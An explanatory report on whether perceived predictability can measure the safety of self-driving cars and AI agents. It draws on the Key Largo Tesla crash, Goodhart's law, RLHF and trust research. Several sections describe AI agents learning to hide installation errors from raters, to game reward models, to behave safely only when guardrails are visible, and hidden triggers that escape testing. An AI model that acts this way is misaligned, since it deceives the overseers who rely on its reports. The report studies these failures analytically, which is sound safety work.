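# Can perceived predictability serve as a safety metric without rewarding appearance over substance?

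## What perceived predictability means and why it might measure safety

Perceived predictability is how well people believe they can foresee what a system, such as a self-driving car, a chatbot or a robot, will do. People often judge a machine safe when its next move seems obvious to them, which makes perceived predictability a natural candidate for a safety metric. An evaluator would ask people how well they can foresee a system's behavior and treat their answers as evidence of how much harm it is likely to do. But this measures people's beliefs rather than the system itself, so a developer can change those beliefs without changing how much harm the system is likely to do, and vice versa.

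A crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much a driver's expectations can differ from what a car does. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's package of driver-assistance features, switched on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62 mph. He then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had thought that if there was a parked car, Autopilot "would stop and not hit it". Michigan Public (2025) reported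 that he said at the trial, "I trusted the technology too much."

The case is ambiguous. Pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control, and after six seconds the dashboard shows an alert that the cruise control will not brake. The two sides dispute whether automatic emergency braking was still active. McGee also testified that he knew the car could not stop in all circumstances and would not react to stop signs. So he knew in general that the car had limits but wrongly believed it would stop for a parked car. The litigation is also unfinished. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn a $243 million jury verdict against Tesla. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that sides with Tesla, lists an appeal as pending.

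Autopilot is a Level 2, or partial automation, system on the driving automation scale set by SAE, an engineering society. The car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. This only works if the driver can tell when the car is about to fail. As a backstop, driver monitoring uses sensors to infer from steering force, gaze or head position whether the driver is paying attention.

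### Three quantities

Perceived predictability needs to be compared with measured predictability, which is how often people's forecasts of a system's behaviour turn out right when tested. The prediction gap is perceived predictability minus measured predictability, on the same cases and in the same units. Someone who expects to get 18 of 20 forecasts right but gets 12 right has a gap of 30 percentage points. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) collected both numbers from the same people, who forecast whether a spacecraft in a computer game would land and then estimated how many of their forecasts had been correct.

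Zhou, Casares and colleagues point out in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026) that nobody can predict every action a self-driving car will take on a journey, and nobody needs to. A passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely. For a safety metric, "Can you tell whether this trip will go wrong?" is therefore a more useful question than "Can you tell what the car will do next?"

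Safety depends on how often a system causes harm and how bad that harm is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The score is one minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule, such as by deleting data it should leave alone, and the expected severity when it does. The formula doesn't include anyone's forecast of what the agent will do, so safety and predictability are separate quantities. The paper also measures what it calls predictability, but defines it as whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. An agent could do very well on that measure even if its users can't predict what it will do.

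Four systems show how the quantities combine.

A calculator is predictable and safe. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that calculators are very unlike people, superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet behave as users expect. Language models are harder to predict because they fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier.

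For a system that is predictable and harmful, Zhou and colleagues supply a program that routes customer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. It is never right, and anyone who knows this can forecast its failure every time. A program that always picks the right department is exactly as predictable. (Another figure in the same comparison looks mistaken. It gives a router that picks at random, and is right 20% of the time, a predictability of 20%. On the stated definition, which is the chance that the best forecaster correctly anticipates whether the system is right, the figure should be 80%, because a forecaster who always answers "wrong" will be correct four times in five. The argument survives, but the slip is instructive: a high hit rate may only mean that the system nearly always fails.)

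In the spacecraft game, the AI's behaviour can be both surprising and safe. Human players often steady the craft over the middle of the screen and then bring it down. The AI first steers outside the landing zone and then slides along the ground into it. When it succeeds, the landing is as good as any other, even though it doesn't look like a good landing halfway through.

McGee's car belongs to the remaining kind, a system that its user feels able to predict and cannot.

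### Why foreseeable failure is worth having

Zhou and colleagues make the most developed case for predictability, which they want AI developers to put ahead of performance. Their main example compares six self-driving cars that each succeed on an average of 62.5% of journeys, across varying levels of fog and winding roads. Car A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on the fog. Cars C and D depend on both, while cars E and F follow no simple pattern. The owner of A can check the map and leave the car at home when the route is bad, but the owner of F can only assume a 62.5% chance of success on any journey.

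They define unpredictability as the smallest forecasting error that anyone in a given group of forecasters could achieve:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v) \right]$$

Here $i$ is the task, $s$ is the system and $u$ is the user. $V$ is whether the outcome is good, $v$ is the outcome that occurs, and $\hat{p}$ is a forecast made by a member of the group $F$. $S$ is a penalty for being wrong, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If a system succeeds 70% of the time whatever the conditions, the best possible forecast is always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. With the best forecast, the penalty is zero for a system that always succeeds or always fails.

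This definition depends heavily on $F$, because a statistical model may predict a system well when the person operating it cannot. In this report, measured predictability is scored on the forecasts people actually make, which may be much worse than the best they could make.

Some evidence suggests that predictability prevents failures in practice. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a small separate model to forecast whether four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Because a model made the forecasts, the result shows that good forecasts are useful, but not that people can make them.

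Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues go further and prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This seems too strong as a general rule, because foreseeing a failure helps only someone who can still avoid it. Passengers already halfway up a mountain when the fog comes down may foresee the problem but be unable to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that more predictable systems are preferable all else being equal, which is easier to accept. Putting predictability ahead of performance assumes that users can decline the bad cases or step in.

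### Why the feeling might be worth measuring

The case for measuring perceived as well as real predictability is that supervisors act on their forecasts, whether or not those forecasts are correct. Kandul and colleagues call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control, because people who cannot foresee a malfunction cannot intervene in time. Drivers who feel sure about the next bend have less reason to watch it and may look at their phones instead. If so, perceived predictability affects how safely people supervise, and anyone responsible for a Level 2 car would want to measure it.

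Research on trust describes the steps between perceived predictability and safety. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, where they reject what it can do. They argue that trust guides whether people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand completely. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, and overtrust is trust beyond what that reliability justifies. Too little trust can also reduce safety. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) note that distrustful drivers may keep control of a car that would have driven more safely by itself.

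Overtrust is a state of mind, whereas overreliance is behaviour that depends on a system more than its reliability justifies, such as ceasing to monitor it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Overtrust and overreliance usually occur together, but not always. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but actual reliance also depends on factors such as saving time and reducing workload. For example, a tired driver may stop monitoring a self-driving car even if he doesn't much trust it.

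The assumption that people rely more on AI that feels predictable needs testing case by case. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors placed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. The researchers also expected errors on simple diagrams to make the tool feel less predictable, and so to lower bids more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could well be chance. But the researchers never asked participants how predictable the tool felt, so moving the errors may not have changed that feeling.

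A more practical argument for perceived predictability is that it is quick to measure. Asking someone a question at the end of a test drive takes seconds. Measured predictability takes more work, since someone has to record forecasts, run the system and compare the results. Counting disasters is slower still, and too slow to be an early guide for the systems that matter most. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no one could verify by counting failures before deciding whether an aircraft is safe.

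Some harms may also give no other early sign. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that overreliance "evolves silently", unlike technical failures. Nobody may notice that a person has stopped checking a system until a check is needed. This is one person's opinion, and Key Largo is a partial counterexample because McGee's behaviour gave an early signal. In three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving, and he frequently pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carried on. People who overrely on a system will also probably report that it is very predictable. A high score is therefore harder to interpret than a low one, since it could occur either when things are going well or when people are relying on the system too much.

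### Reading, selecting and training

A metric's value depends on how people use it. A carmaker could survey drivers about perceived predictability and use the answers only to see where they may be confused. It could also build several designs and select the one with the highest score, or train on the score by repeatedly adjusting the design to raise it. In all three cases the score is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, but the pressure to raise it differs greatly.

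Developers routinely train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each output. A larger gap between two scores means a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring output. Developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For an agent, people may rate a trajectory, the full record of its steps on a task, including tool calls and their results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such feedback as pushing models toward outputs that seem more helpful. If raters preferred whichever agent they felt they could predict, the reward model would learn to estimate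 perceived predictability, and the agent would learn to seem predictable.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives a worked example of why using a test to select systems differs from training them to pass it. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas yield an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains systems without using the test, discards those that fail and keeps the first that passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 10:90 by the test's 90:10 to give 1:1, so the system kept has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the system to pass, and a misaligned system needs only a tiny change to do so, training will probably make that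 change, and the chance stays at about 10%. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well, but offering a million pounds for the translation attracts people who have looked it up.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a judgement about how training tends to go and assumes the test is easy to fool. Selection also has limits. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, choosing a system that passes raises the chance that it is aligned to only 2%.

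A reply on the same site, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts that training on a proxy usually makes it a worse measure but denies that the result must be worse. The odds that a passing system is aligned are the product of two things:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

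Training may ruin the test's ability to discriminate, the first factor on the right, and still increase the share of systems that are good to begin with, the second factor. If training in the example above makes the test worthless because every system passes, it beats selecting only if it also raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to more than 50%. Similarly, training a car to score well on perceived predictability might make it slow down earlier and signal its turns sooner, so that its behavior is actually easier to predict. But the training might instead change only the dashboard, which would show the driver a steadier picture of the road while the car braked exactly as it did before.

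## What theory predicts when a system is trained to feel safe

Theory can help predict whether training on perceived predictability is more likely to improve a car's driving or only its dashboard, and what that depends on. The usual starting point is Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

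This slogan leaves out most of what an evaluator would want to know, including whether the measure will become slightly worse or start to favour the more dangerous system. Two small models show what determines the outcome. Their numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Choosing the system with the best rating

Suppose a company builds many designs and asks drivers how predictable each one feels. The rating is R = S + A, where S is how safe the design is and A is everything else that moves the rating, such as a calm voice or a smooth animation. Both are distances from the average design, so their means are zero. They follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_S and σ_A, and they are independent, meaning that a design's safety tells you nothing about its appearance. The expected safety of a design with rating R is then

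$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid R] = R \cdot \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

The fraction is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting S from R, which equals the covariance of S and R divided by the variance of R. Because A is independent of S, the covariance is σ_S², and the variance of R is the sum of the variances of S and A.

If safety and appearance vary equally, the fraction of a rating gain that reflects safety is one half. A design rated two points above average is, on average, one point safer and one point better-looking. If appearance has twice the standard deviation of safety, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth.

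Suppose the company picks the best-rated of 100 designs, with σ_S = 1. With equal spreads, the winner's rating averages about 3.5 and its safety about 1.8. Picking on safety directly would give an average safety of 2.5. With the wider spread in appearance, the winner's average rating rises to 5.6, but its average safety falls to 1.1.

Even so, selection helps in both cases because expected safety rises with the rating, provided that appearance and safety are independent. If designs that look calm tend to be less safe, perhaps because the display hides warnings, expected safety can fall as the rating rises. If appearance varies twice as much as safety and the correlation between them is −0.6, the company would do slightly better to pick a design at random than to pick the top-rated one.

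The result also depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error in a rating is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the required rating then rises without limit, the expected true value of the systems that pass falls back to the average of the whole pool. This happens because a rating is the sum of true value and error, and an extremely high rating is almost always the result of an extreme error.

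The car example can illustrate a crude version of this. Suppose the spreads are equal again, but one design in 1,000 has a reassuring voice that adds 20 points to its rating and nothing to its safety. The expected safety of the best-rated design then falls from about 1.6 in a pool of 100 designs to about 1.1 in a pool of 10,000, because roughly ten designs in the larger pool have the voice and one of them wins.

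*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the effect of optimising a rating depends on the tails of the goal and the error. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, the highest ratings first stop carrying information about the goal, and then further optimisation makes things worse.

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied RLHF, in which developers normally penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, on the theory that the reward model is only reliable near the outputs it learned from. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often does things the old one almost never did. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails if the error is heavy-tailed. A model can behave exactly as before nearly all the time and, in a tiny fraction of cases, produce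 an output with an extremely high score. If those cases become rarer and their scores higher, the average score can rise without limit while the measured drift shrinks towards zero, and the model need not be any more useful than before. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit.

To find out which kind of error reward models have, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, using two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward and drifted a lot. A ceiling on the reward also prevents the catastrophic case, which is mildly good news for questionnaires,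 since their scales have a maximum. But a reward model trained on people's comparisons doesn't necessarily have a ceiling.

Light tails are less reassuring than they sound, because the good theorem also needs independence. Earlier experiments had found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality is the reason. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, so that the rating is unbiased, but varies only among middling systems. Very high ratings then come almost entirely from middling systems that got lucky. (They say that expected true value falls to the average as the bar rises. Working through the tails, it seems to settle at the top of the middling range instead. Either way it stops improving.)

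### Training the system to earn the rating

Selection takes designs as they come, while training changes them and can move effort from safety into appearance. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between substance *s* and appearance *a*. Effort could mean engineering time or training steps. True safety is √s, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. Raters respond to both, but twice as strongly to appearance:

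$$\text{rating} = \sqrt{s} + 2\sqrt{a}, \qquad s + a = 10$$

At the best-rated split, moving a little effort between substance and appearance leaves the rating unchanged. Extra effort raises the rating at a rate of 1/(2√s) if it goes into substance and 1/√a if it goes into appearance. Setting these rates equal gives a = 4s, so s = 2 and a = 8.

| Substance | Appearance | True safety | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
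| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 |

True safety at the best-rated split is 1.41, less than half of the 3.16 the developer could have achieved. The trade-off is especially poor in the last stretch of training, where going from an even split to the best-rated one raises the rating by 5% but lowers safety by 37%.

The effect of training on the rating also depends on the starting point. A crude early version that put half a unit of effort into substance and half into appearance would have a safety of 0.71, and training it up to the best-rated split would double that. The car would be safer than before but still much less safe than it should be. Raters in this model do notice substance, though not enough, so a system that put everything into appearance would score lower than one that kept some substance.

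Economists studied this problem long before chatbots were trained on human ratings. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills to drill test material. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving geography students test answers to improve a performance rating.

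In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a remodelling contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. A job done without care is worth nothing. The burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, so any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all of that effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for it and doesn't care how that work is divided, so the homeowner can simply ask for care.

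The equivalent for a car or a chatbot is to keep perceived predictability out of the training target. The analogy is imperfect because the argument relies on the contractor having some willingness to do good work. A model has only the dispositions that the rest of its training gave it, so removing a bad target helps only if something else pushes the model towards substance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where rewarding the measured task is a good idea. If doing that task makes the other easier, a bonus for it increases effort on both. A car that plans further ahead may be safer and also feel smoother, in which case a developer who rewarded smoothness would get some safety too. Whether substance and appearance compete or help each other depends on the system, and even within one car they could easily compete in the dashboard while helping each other in the steering.

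### Rewarding what raters believe happened

The effort model simply assumes that raters overweight appearance. One explanation is that they can't see everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

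*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of training on feedback from raters who see only part of what a system does. A rater compares two trajectories using partial evidence, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened in each, works out how good that would be on average, and tends to prefer the one that scores higher. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data and a fixed relation between what happens and what the rater sees, it therefore trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks (J_obs in the paper) rather than how good it is (J).

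Raters can be wrong in two directions. They overestimate a trajectory if it looks better than it is, and underestimate it if it looks worse. Averaging over everything a system does gives an overestimation error, Ē⁺, and an underestimation error, Ē⁻. The paper defines two failures by comparing a trained system with a reference system, normally the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained system has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also looks better (higher J_obs).
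- **Overjustification:** the trained system has a lower underestimation error than the reference but is actually worse (lower J).

The main theorem is that if the best-looking system isn't among the truly best, and the truly best isn't among the best-looking, then the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures. The gap between how good a system looks and how good it is equals Ē⁺ minus Ē⁻. This gap is bigger for the best-looking system than for the truly best one, so the best-looking system must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. The definitions don't require any intent to deceive.

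The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. The total rises to 11 if CUDA installs successfully and falls to −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but if the installation then fails, the total is −5 because the user dislikes having failures hidden. Suppose the installation works half the time.

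With honest logging, the agent earns 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, and the rater sees everything and so estimates the same average. If the agent hides errors, it earns 11 or −5, an average of 3. But after a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that mentions only the drivers. The agent may have hidden a failure, worth −5, or installed the drivers and stopped, worth 1. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to earn an average of 4.5, from 11 and −2. It is worse than honest logging by half a point but looks better by a full point, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

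The rater's suspicion can fix this, but honest logging looks better only if the rater believes there is more than a 5/6 probability that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated rater, the agents' behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

A rater's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the best choice is to install the drivers and stop. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will value that choice at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it accurately, so the agent gets a better rating by doing that. It gives up 3.5 points of real value to avoid appearing to hide something, which is called overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, the agent prints a long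 log that the user doesn't want, to prove that a package installed correctly.

If passengers rate how predictable a car's ride feels and never hear about the obstacles it detected late, leaving those obstacles off the display is deceptive inflation. If the car announces every small correction and the announcements distract the driver from the road, that is overjustification. A car that overjustifies might still score well on perceived predictability, and its behavior might even be easier to forecast.

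The model assumes that raters can calculate an expected value over everything that might have happened, which Lang and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They argue that real raters will probably do at least as badly as these idealised ones. That seems likely for long tasks, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Forecasting from past behaviour

Better raters would not solve everything. Suppose an observer has watched a system for years, seen every outcome and made no mistakes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how much that observer could infer about what the system will do somewhere new.

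The assumptions are generous. The AI acts as if it has an internal model of the world, and it picks the decision that the model predicts will produce the most of some quantity, called its utility. It is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in the environment where people have observed it. The observer knows the utility and has data on the results of every possible decision in that environment. An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

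The paper's example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. A small calculation shows the bounds on what the AI might believe. In the data, 40 of every 100 patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among those 40, treatment 1 succeeds for all and treatment 0 for 20. A second drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 patients respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to succeed for 40 to 100 patients and treatment 0 for 20 to 80. It could therefore think treatment 1 better by as many as 80 patients in 100, or worse by as many as 40. These bounds narrow what the AI could believe, but an observer still can't rule out either choice. The paper constructs two internal models that fit the data equally well and lead to opposite choices.

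The more common the new condition was in the old data, the more an observer can rule out. Suppose instead (these numbers are invented) that 90 of the 100 patients already had that blood pressure, and that treatment 1 succeeded for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 40. Whatever happens with the remaining ten, treatment 1 must succeed for at least 80 of the 100 and treatment 0 for at most 50, so an AI that maximises success won't choose treatment 0. Data from several environments narrows the possibilities further.

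Other questions have no answer at all. If the AI knows that something about the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. Nor can behaviour reveal whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Beliefs about harm are easier to pin down. If 70 in 100 patients do well under a default treatment and 60 under the one the AI chose, then at least 10 and at most 40 would have been better off with the default. (The formula printed in the paper seems to bound the number who do well under both, which looks like a slip.)

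Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs only roughly match reality, the range gets wider. If the AI has learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer has in mind, the range depends on how closely the two are related. When the observer knows nothing about that relationship, which is the case that worries safety researchers most, the data doesn't narrow the range at all.

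A driver who has done a thousand dry commutes may rightly feel able to foresee what the car will do on the next one. At a roadworks site with temporary markings, the driver may feel just as confident with much less evidence to support it. Measured predictability has the same weakness as perceived predictability, because a forecast record from dry commutes covers only those conditions.

People may still be able to predict an AI in new situations. The theorems concern only what behaviour alone can prove when every internal model that fits the data is allowed, including some very strange ones. People routinely make good guesses without such proof, and knowing how a system works would rule out many of the strange models.

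The problem is worse when a system behaves differently under test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with an agent in a grid world containing lava. The agent goes around the lava during tests, when there are visible guardrails, but takes a shortcut through it when the guardrails are gone. A careful agent would pass the same tests, so passing them doesn't show which kind of agent was tested. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't reliably estimate the risk if the expected number of encounters with the trigger is small. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, a tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of never encountering it.

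### When ratings and safety stay together

None of these results says that a rating must diverge from safety. They depend on conditions, and sometimes the conditions don't hold.

One solution is to let raters see the outcomes. If a rater sees everything and judges it correctly apart from random noise, enough comparisons reveal the true value of every trajectory up to a constant, so the best-looking system is the best system. Lang and colleagues add that a perfectly rational rater who already knows exactly how the system behaves would also give the right feedback on average, even without watching. In practice, timing also matters. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes raters who can't see what happened from raters who mispredict what will happen later. For example, a passenger who sees an entire test drive still doesn't see how six months of easy driving will affect their attention.

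Appearance may also be hard to fake. In the effort model, if raters gave appearance half the weight of substance instead of twice, the best-rated split would put 8 units into substance, and safety would be 2.83. If appearance could never exceed substance, because a car can only look smooth by planning ahead, the best-rated split would put 5 units into each, and safety would be 2.24. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the cost of manipulating a measure can play the same role in their theory as random error. A sensible employer would weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work the incentive produces.

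Finally, the optimisation may be too weak to do damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a crude stand-in for human values causes disaster, but that some stand-in improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Similarly, in the reassuring-voice example, a company that compares only ten designs will probably never come across the voice. This protection is temporary if developers keep making their systems more capable without changing the rating.

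### How large the effect is

Theory can't predict how large the divergence will be in practice. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closest to claiming that it can. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training and prove that a system will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They call this a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug.

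The size of the effect depends on a number between 0 and 1 that Wang and Huang call λ, which measures how far the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals it has already absorbed from its designers. Suppose quality has two equally important aspects and grows with the square root of effort, as before, and the evaluation covers only one aspect but gives it its proper weight. If λ is 0.5, the system splits its 10 units of effort 8 to 2. If λ is 0.1, the split is about 5.5 to 4.5. The theorem holds in both cases, but hardly anyone would notice the effect in the second. They say that λ has to be estimated by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

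They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of pairs of tools that might interact rises much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. It is plausible that evaluators will fall behind, but their model doesn't imply that distortion will keep getting worse as a result. In that model, an evaluation that covered nothing would distort nothing, because the system would have only its designers' goals to act on.

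The other models have the same gap, because someone still has to measure how much appearance varies compared with safety, whether the two are independent, and how suspicious raters are of a silent log. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two reward models, but their result did not settle why optimising too hard had gone wrong in earlier experiments. How closely perceived predictability follows measured predictability is still unknown, and finding out requires data from people.

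## What trust questionnaires measure

Most of the data on how predictable people find machines comes from questionnaires about trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Researchers usually include predictability in these questionnaires as one component of trust, a practice that goes back to research on couples.

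### From couples to machines

Until the 1980s, psychologists mostly treated trust as a trait that people bring to everyone they meet. In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) studied it as something that grows within one relationship, and divided it into three parts. According to York University's copy of their scale, predictability concerns how consistent a partner's specific behaviour has been. Dependability concerns whether the partner's character justifies confidence when there is a risk of getting hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in an uncertain future. The researchers expected predictability to develop first and faith last. PsyToolkit, an online collection of psychological tests, reproduces statements from the scale, including "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner."

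Some forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants to give firm results, but thinks the scale has held up well. He also points out that people can be as certain of a bad outcome as of a good one, as when someone fully expects an enemy to do harm. He now calls that distrust, and keeps "low trust" for people who don't know what to expect. This distinction matters for drivers too. One who knows that the car won't stop for a parked truck and one who has no idea what it will do may both give it a low trust score, but only the first can tell when to brake.

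Muir applied the scheme to machines, proposing that operators' trust in automation also depends on predictability, dependability and faith. Muir and Moray (1996) tested this with people supervising a simulated industrial process. They had predicted that trust would grow from predictability to dependability and then to faith, but as *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes, their results suggested the opposite order. If people start with faith in a machine and only later learn what it does, a new owner may give it a high trust score before having any basis for predicting its behavior. Muir and Moray also found that trust rested mainly on how competent the machine seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance.

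Lee and See regrouped these ideas under what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). They put predictability under performance, next to reliability, and describe it as similar to ability. But a complaints router that always picks the wrong department is perfectly predictable and has no ability. Treating the two as similar may be adequate for a spouse or a pump, but a safety metric would have to separate them, and a trust score built on this scheme combines them.

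### Right on average, wrong at the roadworks

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other ways trust can match or fail to match a machine's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system (functional specificity) and changes at the right moment (temporal specificity).

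An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose a car steers successfully through 99 of every 100 bends on motorways, 90 on country roads and 60 at roadworks. Two drivers, Ines and Karl, encounter all three settings equally often, and each estimates how many bends the car will manage.

| | Motorway | Country road | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends the car manages | 99 | 90 | 60 | 83 |
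| Ines's estimate | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Karl's estimate | 95 | 85 | 55 | 78 |

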